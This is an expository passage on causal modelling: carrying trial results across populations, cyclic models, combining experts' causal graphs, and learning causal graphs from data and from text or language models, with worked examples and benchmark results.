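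Suppose that the trial recorded people's language skills instead of their ages. Language skills have no effect on recovery, but they vary with age, and the scores in the two cities differ. New Yorkers might be older, and then the result would need adjusting. Or they might be the same age but acquire the skills earlier, and then the Los Angeles result would apply unchanged and reweighting it would introduce an error. Records of treatment, language skills and recovery aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

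| What the trial recorded | Why the cities differ | How to carry the result across |
|---|---|---|
| age | New Yorkers are older | weight the result at each age by New York's ages |
| language skills | New Yorkers acquire them earlier | use the Los Angeles result unchanged |
| a blood marker through which the treatment partly works | the marker responds differently to the treatment | weight the result at each marker level by how common that level is among New Yorkers who take the treatment |

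Pearl and Bareinboim call this problem *transportability*. They write the assumptions into a *selection diagram*, a causal graph with an extra arrow pointing at every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two places. A variable without an extra arrow is assumed to have the same mechanism in both. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure for deciding from any such diagram whether the result can be carried across.

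The difficult part is drawing the diagram, which Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge takes more knowledge than drawing a causal graph for one place. If every mechanism might differ, the trial in Los Angeles is of no use in New York. Combining studies from ten places into a model with 100 mechanisms may require as many as 1,000 judgments about which mechanisms are the same. Cyc's microtheories also recorded the assumptions behind a statement, but had no formula for adjusting an effect when an assumption changed. Pearl and Bareinboim suspect that scientists avoid drawing the diagram because stated assumptions invite criticism, and so "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

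### Feedback

An economist's model may have an arrow from poverty to illness, and a doctor's model an arrow from illness to poverty. Joining the two graphs creates a cycle, though neither graph had one. Multiplying each variable's probability given its direct causes then no longer gives the probability of a whole situation, because poverty and illness are each a cause of the other.

The usual way to remove a cycle is to add time to the model. Poverty this year affects illness next year, which affects poverty the year after, so the graph has no cycle. The model then needs a copy of every variable for every time step, so 100 variables followed weekly for ten years become 52,000. The builder can reuse the same mechanisms each week but has to find out how long each effect takes.

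Another option is to model only the state in which the system settles. Suppose that two quantities x and y affect each other, so that next week's x is 0.5y + 1 and next week's y is 0.5x + 1. If both start at 0, they go to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. The settled state satisfies two equations that form a cycle:

x = 0.5y + 1  and  y = 0.5x + 1

These equations also give correct answers about interventions. If somebody holds x at 4, y settles at 3. Rubenstein and colleagues proved that this works for linear systems whose background influences stay constant and whose steps always bring different starting points closer together. For these systems, the model of the settled state gives the same settled values as the model over time under every intervention that holds variables at fixed values, so a graph with cycles can be a valid summary of a graph without cycles.

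When those conditions don't hold, the equations can be misleading. If both coefficients are 2 instead of 0.5, the equations still have a solution, with both quantities equal to −1, but a system that starts at 0 goes to 1, 3, 7 and so on without settling.

Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, describe what modellers give up when they allow cycles. Equations without cycles always have exactly one solution, while equations with cycles may have none or several. Even a model that has exactly one can lose it after an intervention. Imagine a microphone connected to a loudspeaker, where x is the sound reaching the microphone, y is the sound from the loudspeaker, and w is the fraction of y that gets back to the microphone:

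x = 1 + w × y  and  y = x

If w is 0, both sounds have level 1. If someone moves the microphone so that w becomes 1, the equations require x = 1 + x, which is impossible. A real sound system would howl, and its loudness would depend on equipment limits that the model leaves out. Bongers and colleagues also found that when there are several solutions, the variables in an equation may no longer be the causes of the variable it describes.

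A modeller can contain some causal loops by treating a group of variables as a black box and dropping the variables inside it. This works if the group has exactly one response to every possible input. The smaller model then gives the same answers about the remaining variables, including answers to counterfactual questions.

### When experts disagree

Even when the variables match and the models describe the same place, the experts who wrote them may disagree, and taking a majority vote on each arrow does not always work. Suppose one expert thinks that A causes B and B causes C, another that B causes C and C causes A, and a third that C causes A and A causes B. Each arrow gets two votes out of three, so the majority's graph is a cycle that none of the experts believes in.

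Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020), in *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, report a general impossibility result by Bradley, Dietrich and List. No method of combining causal graphs can do all of the following: accept any set of graphs, never produce a cycle, decide each arrow only from the experts' opinions about that arrow, treat all arrows alike, and avoid simply following one expert.

Alrajeh and colleagues' method therefore merges only compatible models. Roughly, two models are compatible if, for each variable they share, one is at least as detailed as the other about its causes, and both give it the same value whenever somebody fixes the other shared variables. For example, a model with an arrow from drought to famine can be compatible with one that has arrows from drought to crop failure and from crop failure to famine. The merged model takes the mechanism for famine from the more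 detailed one. It has no cycles, keeps every conclusion of both originals, and can also answer questions about intervening on variables from both models at once.

In one of their examples, expert 1 thinks that political conflict causes famine only by reducing crop yields, while expert 2 thinks that conflict causes famine directly and doesn't affect yields. If conflict changes while yields stay fixed, famine changes according to expert 2 but not expert 1, so their models are incompatible. Expert 3 agrees with expert 2 and adds that government corruption causes conflict.

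A policymaker who has 0.4 confidence in expert 1, 0.6 in expert 2 and 0.5 in expert 3 can calculate a weight for each combination that could be right, and then divide by the total, 0.56:

| Who is right | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| only expert 1 | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08 | 0.14 |
| only expert 2 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 0.32 |
| only expert 3 | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12 | 0.21 |
| experts 2 and 3 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 0.32 |

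Only expert 3's model includes corruption, so the probability that fighting corruption would reduce famine is at most 0.30 / 0.56, or about 0.54.

The calculation assumes that at least one expert is right and that the experts' mistakes are independent, which is doubtful if they trained together or read the same studies. The number of combinations can also double with each expert, so ten experts whose models are all compatible give 1,023 combinations. Alrajeh and colleagues expect policymakers to consult only a few experts. The method assumes that two experts who use the same word mean the same thing, so it could join a model in which "cholesterol" means LDL to one in which it means total cholesterol.

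Many pairs of models are only partly compatible. Two models of radicalisation in American prisons, one for Pennsylvania and the other for Texas, agree that it depends on disorder, the boundary between the prison and radical groups outside, and leadership. But they give different causes of disorder, such as corrupt staff in one and rapid growth in the number of inmates in the other. Alrajeh and colleagues split each model into parts and merged the parts about the boundary. The experts may not disagree about the rest, since each may have left out causes that the other studied. *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas* (2020) develops a method for such cases.

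Splitting a model into parts also makes the parts reusable. Alrajeh and colleagues describe two British inquiries into the deaths of abused children whose models had the same parts for the police, the courts, the medical system and the family. Each part corresponded to a separate institution with its own specialists and relatively few links to the others.

### Cartwright's carburetor

Joining models also assumes that their arrows all stand for the same relation. In *Causation*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that there are many kinds of causal relation with no interesting feature in common. She thinks each of the main theories of causation works well for its proponents' favourite examples but fails on those of its rivals.

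Her counterexample to the do() approach is a carburetor, which mixes fuel and air for a car engine. An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged, a property that philosophers call *modularity*. In a carburetor, the airflow, the fuel supply and the amount of fuel in the chamber follow different laws, but all depend on the shape of the chamber. Changing one law requires redesigning the chamber, which changes the others too. Engineers build carburetors this way because a separate mechanism for each effect would waste space and materials.

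Cartwright also thinks that arrows discard information that ordinary verbs contain. Pistons *suck* air through a narrow passage, and the low-pressure air *sucks* fuel out of a nozzle. Someone who wants better acceleration might widen the passage to let more fuel through. The verbal description shows that this would probably backfire, because the air's pressure drops less in a wider passage, so it sucks out less fuel. One of Pearl's graphs has an arrow from a soil fumigant to the number of eelworms. The fumigant might poison young eelworms or smother their eggs, and the difference would matter to anyone joining the graph to a model of how eelworms become resistant to poison.

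One reply is that different kinds of causation have interventions in common. Whether something sucks, poisons or smothers, one can ask what would happen to the effect if somebody changed the cause. Alrajeh and colleagues note that researchers define interventions in nearly the same way, although they disagree about what counts as the cause of an event. Cartwright accepts that questions about interventions make sense and have clear answers in modular systems, so the dispute is largely about how many systems are modular.

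A modeller could also add the width of the passage as a variable, with arrows to everything it affects, and treat a redesign as an intervention on it. This works well if the modeller knows that the laws share a physical part. But if one team models the airflow and another the fuel supply, both graphs may omit the width, and the joined model then won't show that a change to one law would change the other.

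*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) distinguishes an action in the world from an intervention in a model, and examines what rule determines when an action counts as an intervention. For example, a graph might wrongly show a barometer's needle controlling the air pressure. If someone pushes the needle down and no extra storms come, a defender of the graph could reply that the push was not a real do(barometer low), because a real one would have lowered the pressure. If an action counts as an intervention only when its results match the model, no experiment can refute a causal network that fits the observational data. The paper proves that several appealing requirements for a rule jointly force this circularity. It also gives five rules that avoid it, under which a model's predictions can turn out false.

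### Learning the variables from raw data

In all these methods, people choose the variables. Researchers in *causal representation learning* want a program to find them in raw data, such as images. They assume that hidden variables affect one another according to an unknown causal graph and that an unknown function, the *mixing*, turns these variables into the raw data. A camera, for example, turns the positions of a lamp and several objects into a grid of pixels. The program tries to recover the hidden variables and the graph from the pixels.

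Without further assumptions, a program cannot identify the right variables from data alone, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out. Suppose that LDL and HDL varied independently and both followed bell curves with the same spread. Their sum (total cholesterol) and their difference would also be independent and follow bell curves, so a program could return those two variables instead of LDL and HDL and fit the data equally well.

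Even in good conditions, learning methods can't be expected to recover the true variables exactly. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes the usual goal as recovery up to names and scales, so that each learned variable corresponds to one true variable. Learning temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius would count as a success, but learning a blend of temperature and pressure would not. Some theorems guarantee only that each group of learned variables corresponds to a group of true ones.

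The theorems obtain such guarantees by assuming extra data or by restricting the hidden variables and the mixing. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) surveys the main combinations:

| Data | Further assumptions |
|---|---|
| separate data sets, each under an intervention on one unknown hidden variable | hidden variables obey linear equations with bell-curve noise, while the mixing can be nonlinear |
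| data under unknown interventions | a smooth, reversible mixing, with no fixed form for the hidden equations |
| data under unknown interventions on several hidden variables at once | a linear mixing |
| pairs of observations before and after a random intervention | the same background conditions in both |

Most of these results concern what a program could recover from unlimited data. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, proved guarantees for limited samples when the mixing is linear. The number of different interventions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of hidden variables, so going from 100 variables to 10,000 doubles it. The interventions can affect several variables at once, and nobody has to plan or record which ones. This makes the data much easier to collect in a laboratory, but it doesn't help in fields such as economics, where experiments on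 the whole system are rarely possible.

It is also hard to tell whether a program has found the right variables. Researchers score its variables against the true ones, which requires test data whose true variables they already know. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) found that each common score depends on assumptions about how the true variables are distributed, how many variables the program returns and how large the sample is. It also found that the scores fail in predictable ways when those assumptions are wrong.

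Discovering variables automatically would not remove the problem of joining models either. Two programs trained on different data would each return variables in their own order and on their own scales, and somebody would still have to match the variables in one model to those in the other.

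## Learning causal graphs from data

Once people have agreed on the variables and measured them in many cases, a program can try to infer the arrows of the causal graph from the measurements, which researchers call *causal discovery*. A single correlation doesn't show the direction of causation, but the pattern of correlations among three or more variables rules out many graphs, and sometimes all but one.

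### What three variables can reveal

A low barometer reading and a storm are correlated because both depend on the air pressure. Among low-pressure days, the chance of a storm is 0.8 whatever the barometer reads, so the correlation disappears. Two incorrect causal graphs, barometer → pressure → storm and storm → pressure → barometer, produce the same pattern.

A common effect produces a different pattern. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, describes a population in which anxiety and weight are uncorrelated, but each is correlated with high blood pressure. If blood pressure caused either of them, anxiety and weight would be correlated too, so both arrows must point into blood pressure. Among people with the same blood pressure, anxiety and weight are negatively correlated, because someone with high blood pressure who isn't anxious is more likely to be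 heavy. This is the same explaining away as in the example of two diseases that can each cause a fever.

| Graph | X and Z overall | X and Z among cases with the same Y |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | correlated | independent |
| X ← Y ← Z | correlated | independent |
| X ← Y → Z | correlated | independent |
| X → Y ← Z | independent | correlated |

Graphs that imply the same independences are *Markov equivalent*. Observational data can't distinguish them, however large the sample, unless one assumes something about the form of the mechanisms. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved in 1990 that two acyclic graphs are equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same common effects of two unlinked causes.

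Three variables allow 25 acyclic graphs, which fall into 11 groups:

| Arrows | Graphs | Groups of equivalent graphs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| one | 6 | 3 |
| two, forming a chain or a common cause | 9 | 3 |
| two, forming a common effect | 3 | 3 |
| three | 6 | 1 |

The six graphs with three arrows are all equivalent because none of them implies any independence. Data can narrow down larger graphs much further, since they usually have more pairs of variables without a link.

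### Hidden causes and effects that cancel

Reading arrows from correlations requires two assumptions. The *Markov assumption* is that once the values of a variable's direct causes are known, nothing else helps to predict it except its own effects. The assumption can fail if the list of variables leaves out a common cause. In Papineau's example, suppose that social class, which is unmeasured, affects both anxiety and blood pressure, but anxiety does not affect blood pressure. The three measured variables would show the same correlations as before, and a program would wrongly draw an arrow from anxiety to blood pressure.

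This problem arises only when the missing variable is a *common* cause. If it is a step between a cause and its effect, leaving it out just makes an indirect effect look direct. Papineau notes that epidemiologists and social scientists often think a careful choice of variables can deal with missing common causes, while enthusiasts for evidence-based medicine trust only randomised trials. The Markov assumption also fails for quantities that merely rise over the same period, such as the water level in Venice and the price of bread in London.

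The second assumption, *faithfulness*, is that every independence in the data comes from the shape of the graph, not from a numerical coincidence. Suppose that an hour of exercise burns 300 calories but also makes people eat 300 calories more. The two effects on weight cancel exactly, so exercise and weight are uncorrelated. Because each is still correlated with food intake, a program that assumes faithfulness will infer that food intake is their common effect, and so wrongly that weight causes eating.

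Exact cancellation is unlikely by chance, but a thermostat is designed to produce it. The heating runs harder on cold days, so outdoor and indoor temperatures are almost uncorrelated. Bodies regulate their temperature and blood sugar in a similar way. Partial cancellation is also a problem because weak correlations are hard to detect. The standard error of a correlation near zero is about 1/√n for n cases, so it takes about 40,000 cases to distinguish a correlation of 0.01 from zero at the usual significance threshold.

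### The PC algorithm on four variables

The best-known method of this kind is the *PC algorithm*, named after the first names of its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. Suppose anxiety and weight both raise blood pressure, high blood pressure causes strokes, and the causal graph has no other arrows. The algorithm receives only measurements of these four variables.

1. It links every pair of variables, which gives six links without directions.
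2. It tests each pair for correlation. Anxiety and weight are uncorrelated, so it removes their link.
3. It tests the remaining pairs again while holding one other variable fixed. Among people with the same blood pressure, neither anxiety nor weight is correlated with stroke, so two more links go. The three that remain all involve blood pressure.
4. It repeats the tests with two variables held fixed. No more links disappear, and no variable has enough neighbours for a larger test.
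5. It looks for common effects. Anxiety and weight both have a link to blood pressure but not to each other, and they were independent without holding blood pressure fixed. Both arrows must therefore point into blood pressure.
6. It works out what follows. If stroke caused high blood pressure, then anxiety and stroke would be two separate causes of it and would be uncorrelated. They are correlated, so the arrow runs from blood pressure to stroke.

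The program has picked one of the 543 possible acyclic graphs on four variables. If the variables had formed a chain, it would have found the three links but not their directions, leaving four equivalent graphs.

With real data, each step depends on statistical tests that are sometimes wrong, and an early mistake changes the later steps. *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data* (2008) points out that on a finite sample, the PC algorithm can produce conflicting arrows or return a partly directed graph whose remaining edges can't be directed without creating a cycle or a new common effect.

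### Scores, continuous optimisation and the shape of the noise

*Score-based* methods rate a whole graph by its fit to the data minus a penalty for each parameter, and they add or remove arrows as long as the score improves. *Continuous-optimisation* methods instead store the strength of every possible arrow as a number and adjust all the numbers together, as in training a neural network. They include a penalty that reaches zero only when the graph has no cycles.

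Some methods can also choose between Markov-equivalent graphs by assuming that each effect is a function of its causes plus independent noise. Suppose y = x² + noise, and x is equally likely to be positive or negative. Predicting y from x leaves errors of the same typical size for every x. Predicting x from y leaves larger errors when y is near 4, where x is near either 2 or −2, than when y is near 0, where x is near 0. Only the correct direction gives errors that are independent of the assumed cause. If the function is a straight line and the noise follows a bell curve, both directions fit equally well and this test fails.

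### What grows with the number of variables

The number of possible graphs grows extremely fast:

| Variables | Acyclic graphs |
|---|---|
| 3 | 25 |
| 4 | 543 |
| 5 | 29,281 |
| 10 | about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ |

Scoring every possible causal graph on ten variables would take about 130 years at a billion graphs a second. This search accounts for most of the difficulty of learning a graph. Markov equivalence adds comparatively little, because a group of equivalent graphs on ten variables has fewer than four members on average.

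A program can search for the best-scoring graph without scoring every graph, but probably no algorithm can find it quickly in every case. David Chickering proved in 1996 that finding it is NP-hard, even when each variable has at most two direct causes. He and two colleagues later showed that the problem stays hard with unlimited data. This difficulty is separate from that of answering queries with a graph that is already known.

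PC avoids searching over graphs, but the number of tests it runs depends on how dense the graph is. With 100 variables there are 4,950 pairs, and each pair can be tested with any two of the other 98 variables held fixed, which gives about 24 million possible tests. Holding ten variables fixed gives about 7 × 10¹⁶. If PC makes no errors, it never needs to hold fixed more variables than the largest number of neighbours that any variable has (*Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning*, 2012). It therefore skips nearly all of these tests when each variable has only a few neighbours.

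Denser graphs also need more data. Holding ten yes/no variables fixed divides the cases into 1,024 groups, so 10,000 patients leave about ten in each group. No realistic dataset would be large enough for a finding with 150 possible causes, like some of those in QMR-DT. If the graph is sparse, however, the number of variables matters little. In *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm*, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2008) proved that for variables that follow bell curves, PC finds the right links even when the number of variables grows as any fixed power of the sample size. The main condition is that each variable has few neighbours compared with the number of cases.

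### What prior knowledge and experiments add

Knowing the order of the variables, for example because some happen before others, removes most of the difficulty. Because no cycle is possible, the program can take one variable at a time and choose its direct causes from the variables that come before it. For ten variables in a known order, it compares 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 sets of causes. People rarely know the whole order, but partial knowledge helps. *A Knowledge-Informed Pretrained Model for Causal Discovery* (2026) combines data with rough prior knowledge of this kind, and some researchers ask language models to judge the likely direction of an arrow.

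Experiments can determine causal directions that observation leaves open. Suppose X and Y have a direct link and no hidden common cause. If Y changes when a researcher sets X, the arrow runs from X to Y. Otherwise, it runs from Y to X. When three variables form a chain, or one of them causes the other two, a single experiment on the variable linked to both others determines the direction of both arrows.

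Frederick Eberhardt, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines showed that N − 1 experiments are enough to learn the causal graph of N variables, even in the worst case, if each experiment sets only one variable. Every pair then includes a variable that some experiment has set. If an experiment can randomly set many variables at once, about log₂ N experiments are enough, along with ordinary observation. Each variable gets a different binary number, and the k-th experiment sets every variable whose k-th digit is 1. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so some experiment sets one of them and leaves the other free.

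For 1,000 variables, that means 999 experiments that each set one variable, or ten that each set about 500 at once. Setting that many at once is rarely possible outside a computer. Both counts assume that every test gives the right answer, so they don't include the cases needed to make the tests reliable.

### Eleven signalling molecules

The best-known success of causal discovery is a small biological network. In *Causal Protein-Signaling Networks Derived from Multiparameter Single-Cell Data*, Sachs, Perez and colleagues (2005) studied 11 proteins and fatty molecules that pass signals inside human immune cells. They measured all 11 at once in thousands of cells under nine conditions, treating each cell as a separate case. Two conditions stimulated the cells in a general way, and the other seven included a chemical that activated or blocked particular molecules. A score-based program then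 searched for a good graph by changing one arrow at a time.

*Voting-based integration algorithm improves causal network learning from interventional and observational data* gives the usual summary of the result, which is that the program found 17 arrows, 15 of them well established in the biological literature and two supported by at least one study. It missed three known arrows and added no false ones. The result is impressive because there are about 3 × 10²² possible acyclic graphs on 11 variables.

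Later work makes this result look less secure. *Reconstructing Causal Biological Networks through Active Learning* applied another method to the same 7,466 cells and scored 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the cells from the experiments did not improve the score, perhaps because some of the chemicals changed a molecule's activity without setting its measured amount. *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* lists reasons researchers dispute even the 20-arrow graph used as the correct answer. The chemicals may have affected other molecules, the real network may contain cycles, there may be hidden common causes, and the accepted graph doesn't fully match the data.

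### Hundreds of genes

Biologists can now switch down hundreds of genes, one per cell, and measure the activity of many genes in each cell. Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues (2022), in *CausalBench*, used such data to compare causal-discovery methods on two types of human cell:

| Cell type | Cells | Cells with no gene switched down | Genes switched down |
|---|---|---|---|
| K562 | 162,751 | 10,691 | 622 |
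| RPE1 | 162,733 | 11,485 | 383 |

Nobody knows the true graph for these genes, so Chevalley and colleagues judged the results in two ways. They checked whether the linked genes appear together in databases of known interactions. They also used held-out cells to check whether reducing gene A's activity changed gene B's when a method drew an arrow from A to B, and left it unchanged when a method drew no path between them.

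Methods that used the experiments did no better than methods that used only the untouched cells, although in theory the experiments should have given them a large advantage. Most methods couldn't handle all the genes within the 30-hour limit, so Chevalley and colleagues ran them on smaller groups of genes and merged the results. Splitting the genes this way can put a common cause in a different group from its effects. Many of the methods also assume there are no cycles, but genes often regulate each other in loops.

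A public competition produced much better methods, which Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues (2025) reported in the published version of the benchmark. Mean Difference, one of the two best, simply ranks pairs of genes by how much turning down the first changes the average activity of the second. If A affects C only through B, the method will also list an arrow from A to C. The benchmark's test on held-back cells doesn't penalise this, because it can't separate direct effects from indirect ones.

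A list of total effects shows what happens when a single gene is turned down, but it is not a causal graph. Researchers can't use it to predict the effect of a combination that nobody has tried, such as turning down gene A while holding gene B constant.

*Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* (Sprengel and Velten, November 2026) reports a more detailed test. On simulated networks of 10 genes, the best method scored 0.92 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of predicted arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found, giving more weight to the former. GIES, a score-based method that uses experiments, scored 0.76 on these networks and 0.30 on simulated networks of 40 genes with a more realistic shape. DCDI, a continuous-optimisation method that did very well on the small networks, failed to finish within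 48 hours on networks of more than 50 genes. Adding realistic measurement noise also sharply reduced the accuracy of the two methods that did best on 10 genes.

They then ran the methods on real data from melanoma cells. With all 221 genes, the graphs from any two methods shared at most 4.8% of their arrows, so most, if not all, of the graphs must be largely wrong. Mean Difference again tended to score best on the indirect measures. Laboratories can't yet replace such experiments with neural networks that predict their results, because Alwani and Wang found in *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes* that these predictions undermine recovery of the causal graph.

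### Variances that gave away the answer

Because true graphs are rarely known, researchers mostly test their methods on simulated data. They draw a random graph, give each variable a mechanism, generate cases and check whether a method recovers the graph. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) showed that the usual way of simulating data reveals much of the graph.

When each variable adds noise to what it receives from its causes, variances tend to rise along the arrows of the causal graph, so sorting the variables by variance is a way to guess the causal order. For example, if x is noise with variance 1, y is x plus new noise with variance 1, and z is y plus new noise with variance 1, then x, y and z have variances 1, 2 and 3. Reisach and colleagues found that a simple baseline that sorts variables this way matched some leading continuous-optimisation methods.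 When they rescaled every variable to the same variance, those methods no longer found the right graph or even an equivalent one.

In real data, a variable's variance depends on its units. Recording height in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by 10,000 but doesn't change what causes what. Rescaling only partly fixes the simulations, because the same ways of generating data also leave a pattern in the correlations that a method could exploit. Variances can still carry some information in real data when every variable is measured in the same way. In the original CausalBench comparison, the sorting baseline ranked first on one of the two cell types, ahead of methods with a much stronger theoretical basis.

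### Pretrained models and larger graphs

Since 2022, researchers have increasingly trained neural networks on many simulated data sets with known causal graphs. A trained network can then produce a graph for a new data set without a search. *Arrow* (2026) describes one such model that always outputs a graph without cycles. These models are fast. In *CausalArena*, a September 2026 comparison of 18 methods, Li, Liu and colleagues found that Arrow took 0.08 seconds per graph on average once it was loaded, compared with about 20 seconds for PC.

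Li and colleagues tested the methods on 1,200 simulated systems and on 13 real data sets with published graphs. They used the *F1 score*, which is 1 for a perfect graph and 0.5 if, for example, half of the predicted arrows are correct and the method finds half of the true ones. The table gives the results from observation alone for three of the seven pretrained models:

| Model | Randomly generated systems | Simulated everyday processes | Simulated scientific formulas | Real data |
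|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| TabCausal | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| CDFM | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

Of the three models, the one that did best on every kind of simulation did worst on real data. On the randomly generated systems, the PC algorithm scored 0.31, and a control that orders the variables randomly scored 0.28. A pretrained model's score also depends partly on how closely the test resembles its training data, and later models can be trained on any public test.

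More data helps only up to a point. On simulated systems of 30 variables, FoundCause scored 0.43 with 100 cases, 0.64 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 10,000. Most methods got worse as the number of variables rose, and FoundCause's score fell from 0.67 at 10 variables to 0.56 at 100.

*CauScale* (2026) presents a pretrained model whose results varied widely between tests. On the paper's own simulated data with 100 variables and linear mechanisms, the model achieved 99.6% mean average precision, a measure of how well it ranks true arrows above false ones. On Li and colleagues' systems of the same size, its F1 score was 0.48. It also produced cycles on graphs of 1,000 variables, twice as many as in its largest training graphs. In the worst case, with a type of mechanism absent from its training data, the researchers had to remove an average of 103 arrows per graph to break the cycles.

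Score-based search can also reach this size. Suhr, Xu and Vreeken (2026), in *Mapping and Advancing the Scalability–Accuracy Frontier of Nonlinear Causal Discovery*, found that the most accurate older method they tested spent most of its time fitting similar models to the same data. Their program, SPADE, calculates sums over the cases once and reuses them. For n cases and d variables, this cuts the work of its fastest version from roughly n × d³ steps to n × d² + d³, about 600 times fewer for 2,500 cases and 800 variables. In practice, a problem of that size took 99 seconds instead of 12.5 hours.

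SPADE also recovered simulated graphs of 1,600 variables in minutes, more accurately than the pretrained and continuous-optimisation methods that could handle that size. The simulations were favourable, with about three links per variable, no hidden common causes and independent noise added to each effect. Graphs of this size are still small for genomics, where researchers now want tens of thousands of variables, according to *Relaxed Sparsest-Permutation Formulation for Causal Discovery at Scale* (2026). Search can handle much larger graphs if it assumes every mechanism is linear. In 2017, Joseph Ramsey and colleagues tested a score-based program on sparse simulated graphs with up to a million variables.

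Suhr and colleagues also tried SPADE on the Causal Chambers, laboratory devices built so that researchers know which parts affect which. SPADE had the best F1 score of the methods they compared, but it was only 0.50. CauScale scored 0.27. For most other real data sets, even the published graphs are uncertain, because they come from experts' judgement or limited experiments.

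## Collecting causal claims from text and language models

Causal discovery needs measurements of every variable in the same cases, such as the same cells or patients. For most subjects nobody has such data, but people have written a lot about what causes what. Some researchers therefore collect causal triples from text, or from language models trained on text, and join them into a graph. This is far faster than entering knowledge by hand, as Cyc's builders did.

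### From a sentence to a graph

The usual procedure is to find sentences that mention a cause and its effect, extract a triple from each, decide which phrases name the same thing, and connect the triples. Heindorf, Scholten and colleagues (2020), in *CauseNet*, did this with 733 million English web pages:

1. They began with eight well-known pairs, such as smoking and cancer. A program searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both halves of a pair and recorded the grammatical pattern that linked them, such as "X leads to Y".
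2. The program used the patterns to find new pairs, and the new pairs to find more patterns. After two rounds it had 53 patterns, which the team then applied to the web pages.
3. A second program, trained on sentences that the team had marked by hand, found where each cause and effect began and ended. It had to pick out "lack of exercise", for example, and not just "exercise".
4. The team merged phrases that had the same spelling once capital letters and words such as "the" were gone.

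The resulting collection has 11.6 million relations between 12.2 million phrases, including some relations from Wikipedia's lists and fact boxes. Heindorf and colleagues checked samples by hand and estimated that 83% of the relations were correct. The estimate was 96% for the 197,806 relations that at least two different patterns had found or that came from the lists and boxes.

"Correct" here means that the sentence made the claim, not that the claim is true. CauseNet includes the claim that vaccination causes autism. Its second most productive pattern, with about 890,000 relations, is "associated with", which often describes only a correlation. The direction of the arrow depends on the grammar, so "cancer associated with smoking" gives an arrow from smoking to cancer, but "cancer is associated with smoking" gives one from cancer to smoking.

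### The collections before 2025

Earlier collections relied more on people. ConceptNet, a public store of everyday facts contributed largely by volunteers, has 21,485 causal relations in English. For *ATOMIC* (2018), crowd workers wrote down what usually comes before and after 24,313 everyday events. *COMET-ATOMIC 2020* (Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020) extended ATOMIC and added part of ConceptNet. One of its events is "X runs out of steam", which typically requires doing something tiring and leads to drinking some water.

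Hwang and colleagues also asked crowd workers to judge 3,000 random triples from each of four collections, including TransOMCS, which a program had extracted from web text.

| Collection | Where the triples came from | Size | Share judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet | mostly volunteers | 21,485 causal relations in English | 90% (its "Causes" relation) |
| ATOMIC | crowd workers | 877,108 triples | 86% to 89% |
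| ATOMIC 2020 | crowd workers and ConceptNet | 1.33 million triples | 91% |
| TransOMCS | automatic extraction | 18.5 million triples | 42% |
| CauseNet, all | automatic extraction | 11.6 million relations | 83% |
| CauseNet, strict | automatic extraction | 197,806 relations | 96% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable. The crowd workers judged whether a statement was plausible, and they accepted statements that are only sometimes true, while CauseNet's figures measure how accurately it extracted claims from text. Many triples in ATOMIC and TransOMCS also aren't causal.

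Even the large collections cover little. At most 0.3% of the triples in either ATOMIC or ConceptNet also appeared in the other, partly because ATOMIC is about social behaviour and ConceptNet is mostly about objects and categories. Hwang and colleagues concluded that no hand-made collection would ever be complete, and that the best use of such collections might be to train language models. Models now score almost perfectly on the older tests of general everyday knowledge, but Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner (2026) found in *CommonWhy* that strong models still often invent facts when explaining things about particular people and events.

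### Asking a language model for the triples

A language model can also write the causal statements itself. Mahadevan (2025), in *Large Causal Models from Large Language Models*, describes a system called DEMOCRITUS that asks a model for a subject's subtopics, then for their subtopics, and so on. For each topic it requests causal questions and short statements such as "X causes Y", and turns the statements into triples. A run on economics covered 7,004 topics and produced tens of thousands of triples in 16 hours on one desktop computer. At their average rate, Cyc's staff would have needed more than a person-year to produce that many.

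Across nine domains, DEMOCRITUS turned 90,016 statements into 54,514 concepts and 57,390 relations, or about one relation per concept. This ratio may be low partly because the system treats every distinct phrase as a separate variable. In Mahadevan's example about gold, demand from investors seeking safety causes "price of gold rises", a falling dollar leads to "higher gold prices", and geopolitical instability influences "gold accumulation and prices". All three effects concern the price of gold, but they are separate variables, so someone who looks up the causes of "higher gold prices" will find the dollar and miss the other two.

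The graph for biology has 36,720 variables and only 21,621 arrows. Since each arrow can join at most two separate pieces into one, the graph has at least 15,099 pieces. The largest has 153 variables. DEMOCRITUS places related phrases near each other on a map, and the maps show clear clusters by subject. But two nearby phrases are still separate variables, and an arrow into one doesn't lead to the other. Mahadevan warns that the mapping step can make false triples look coherent. No data or experiments have confirmed the arrows, and Mahadevan presents them as hypotheses for experts to examine.

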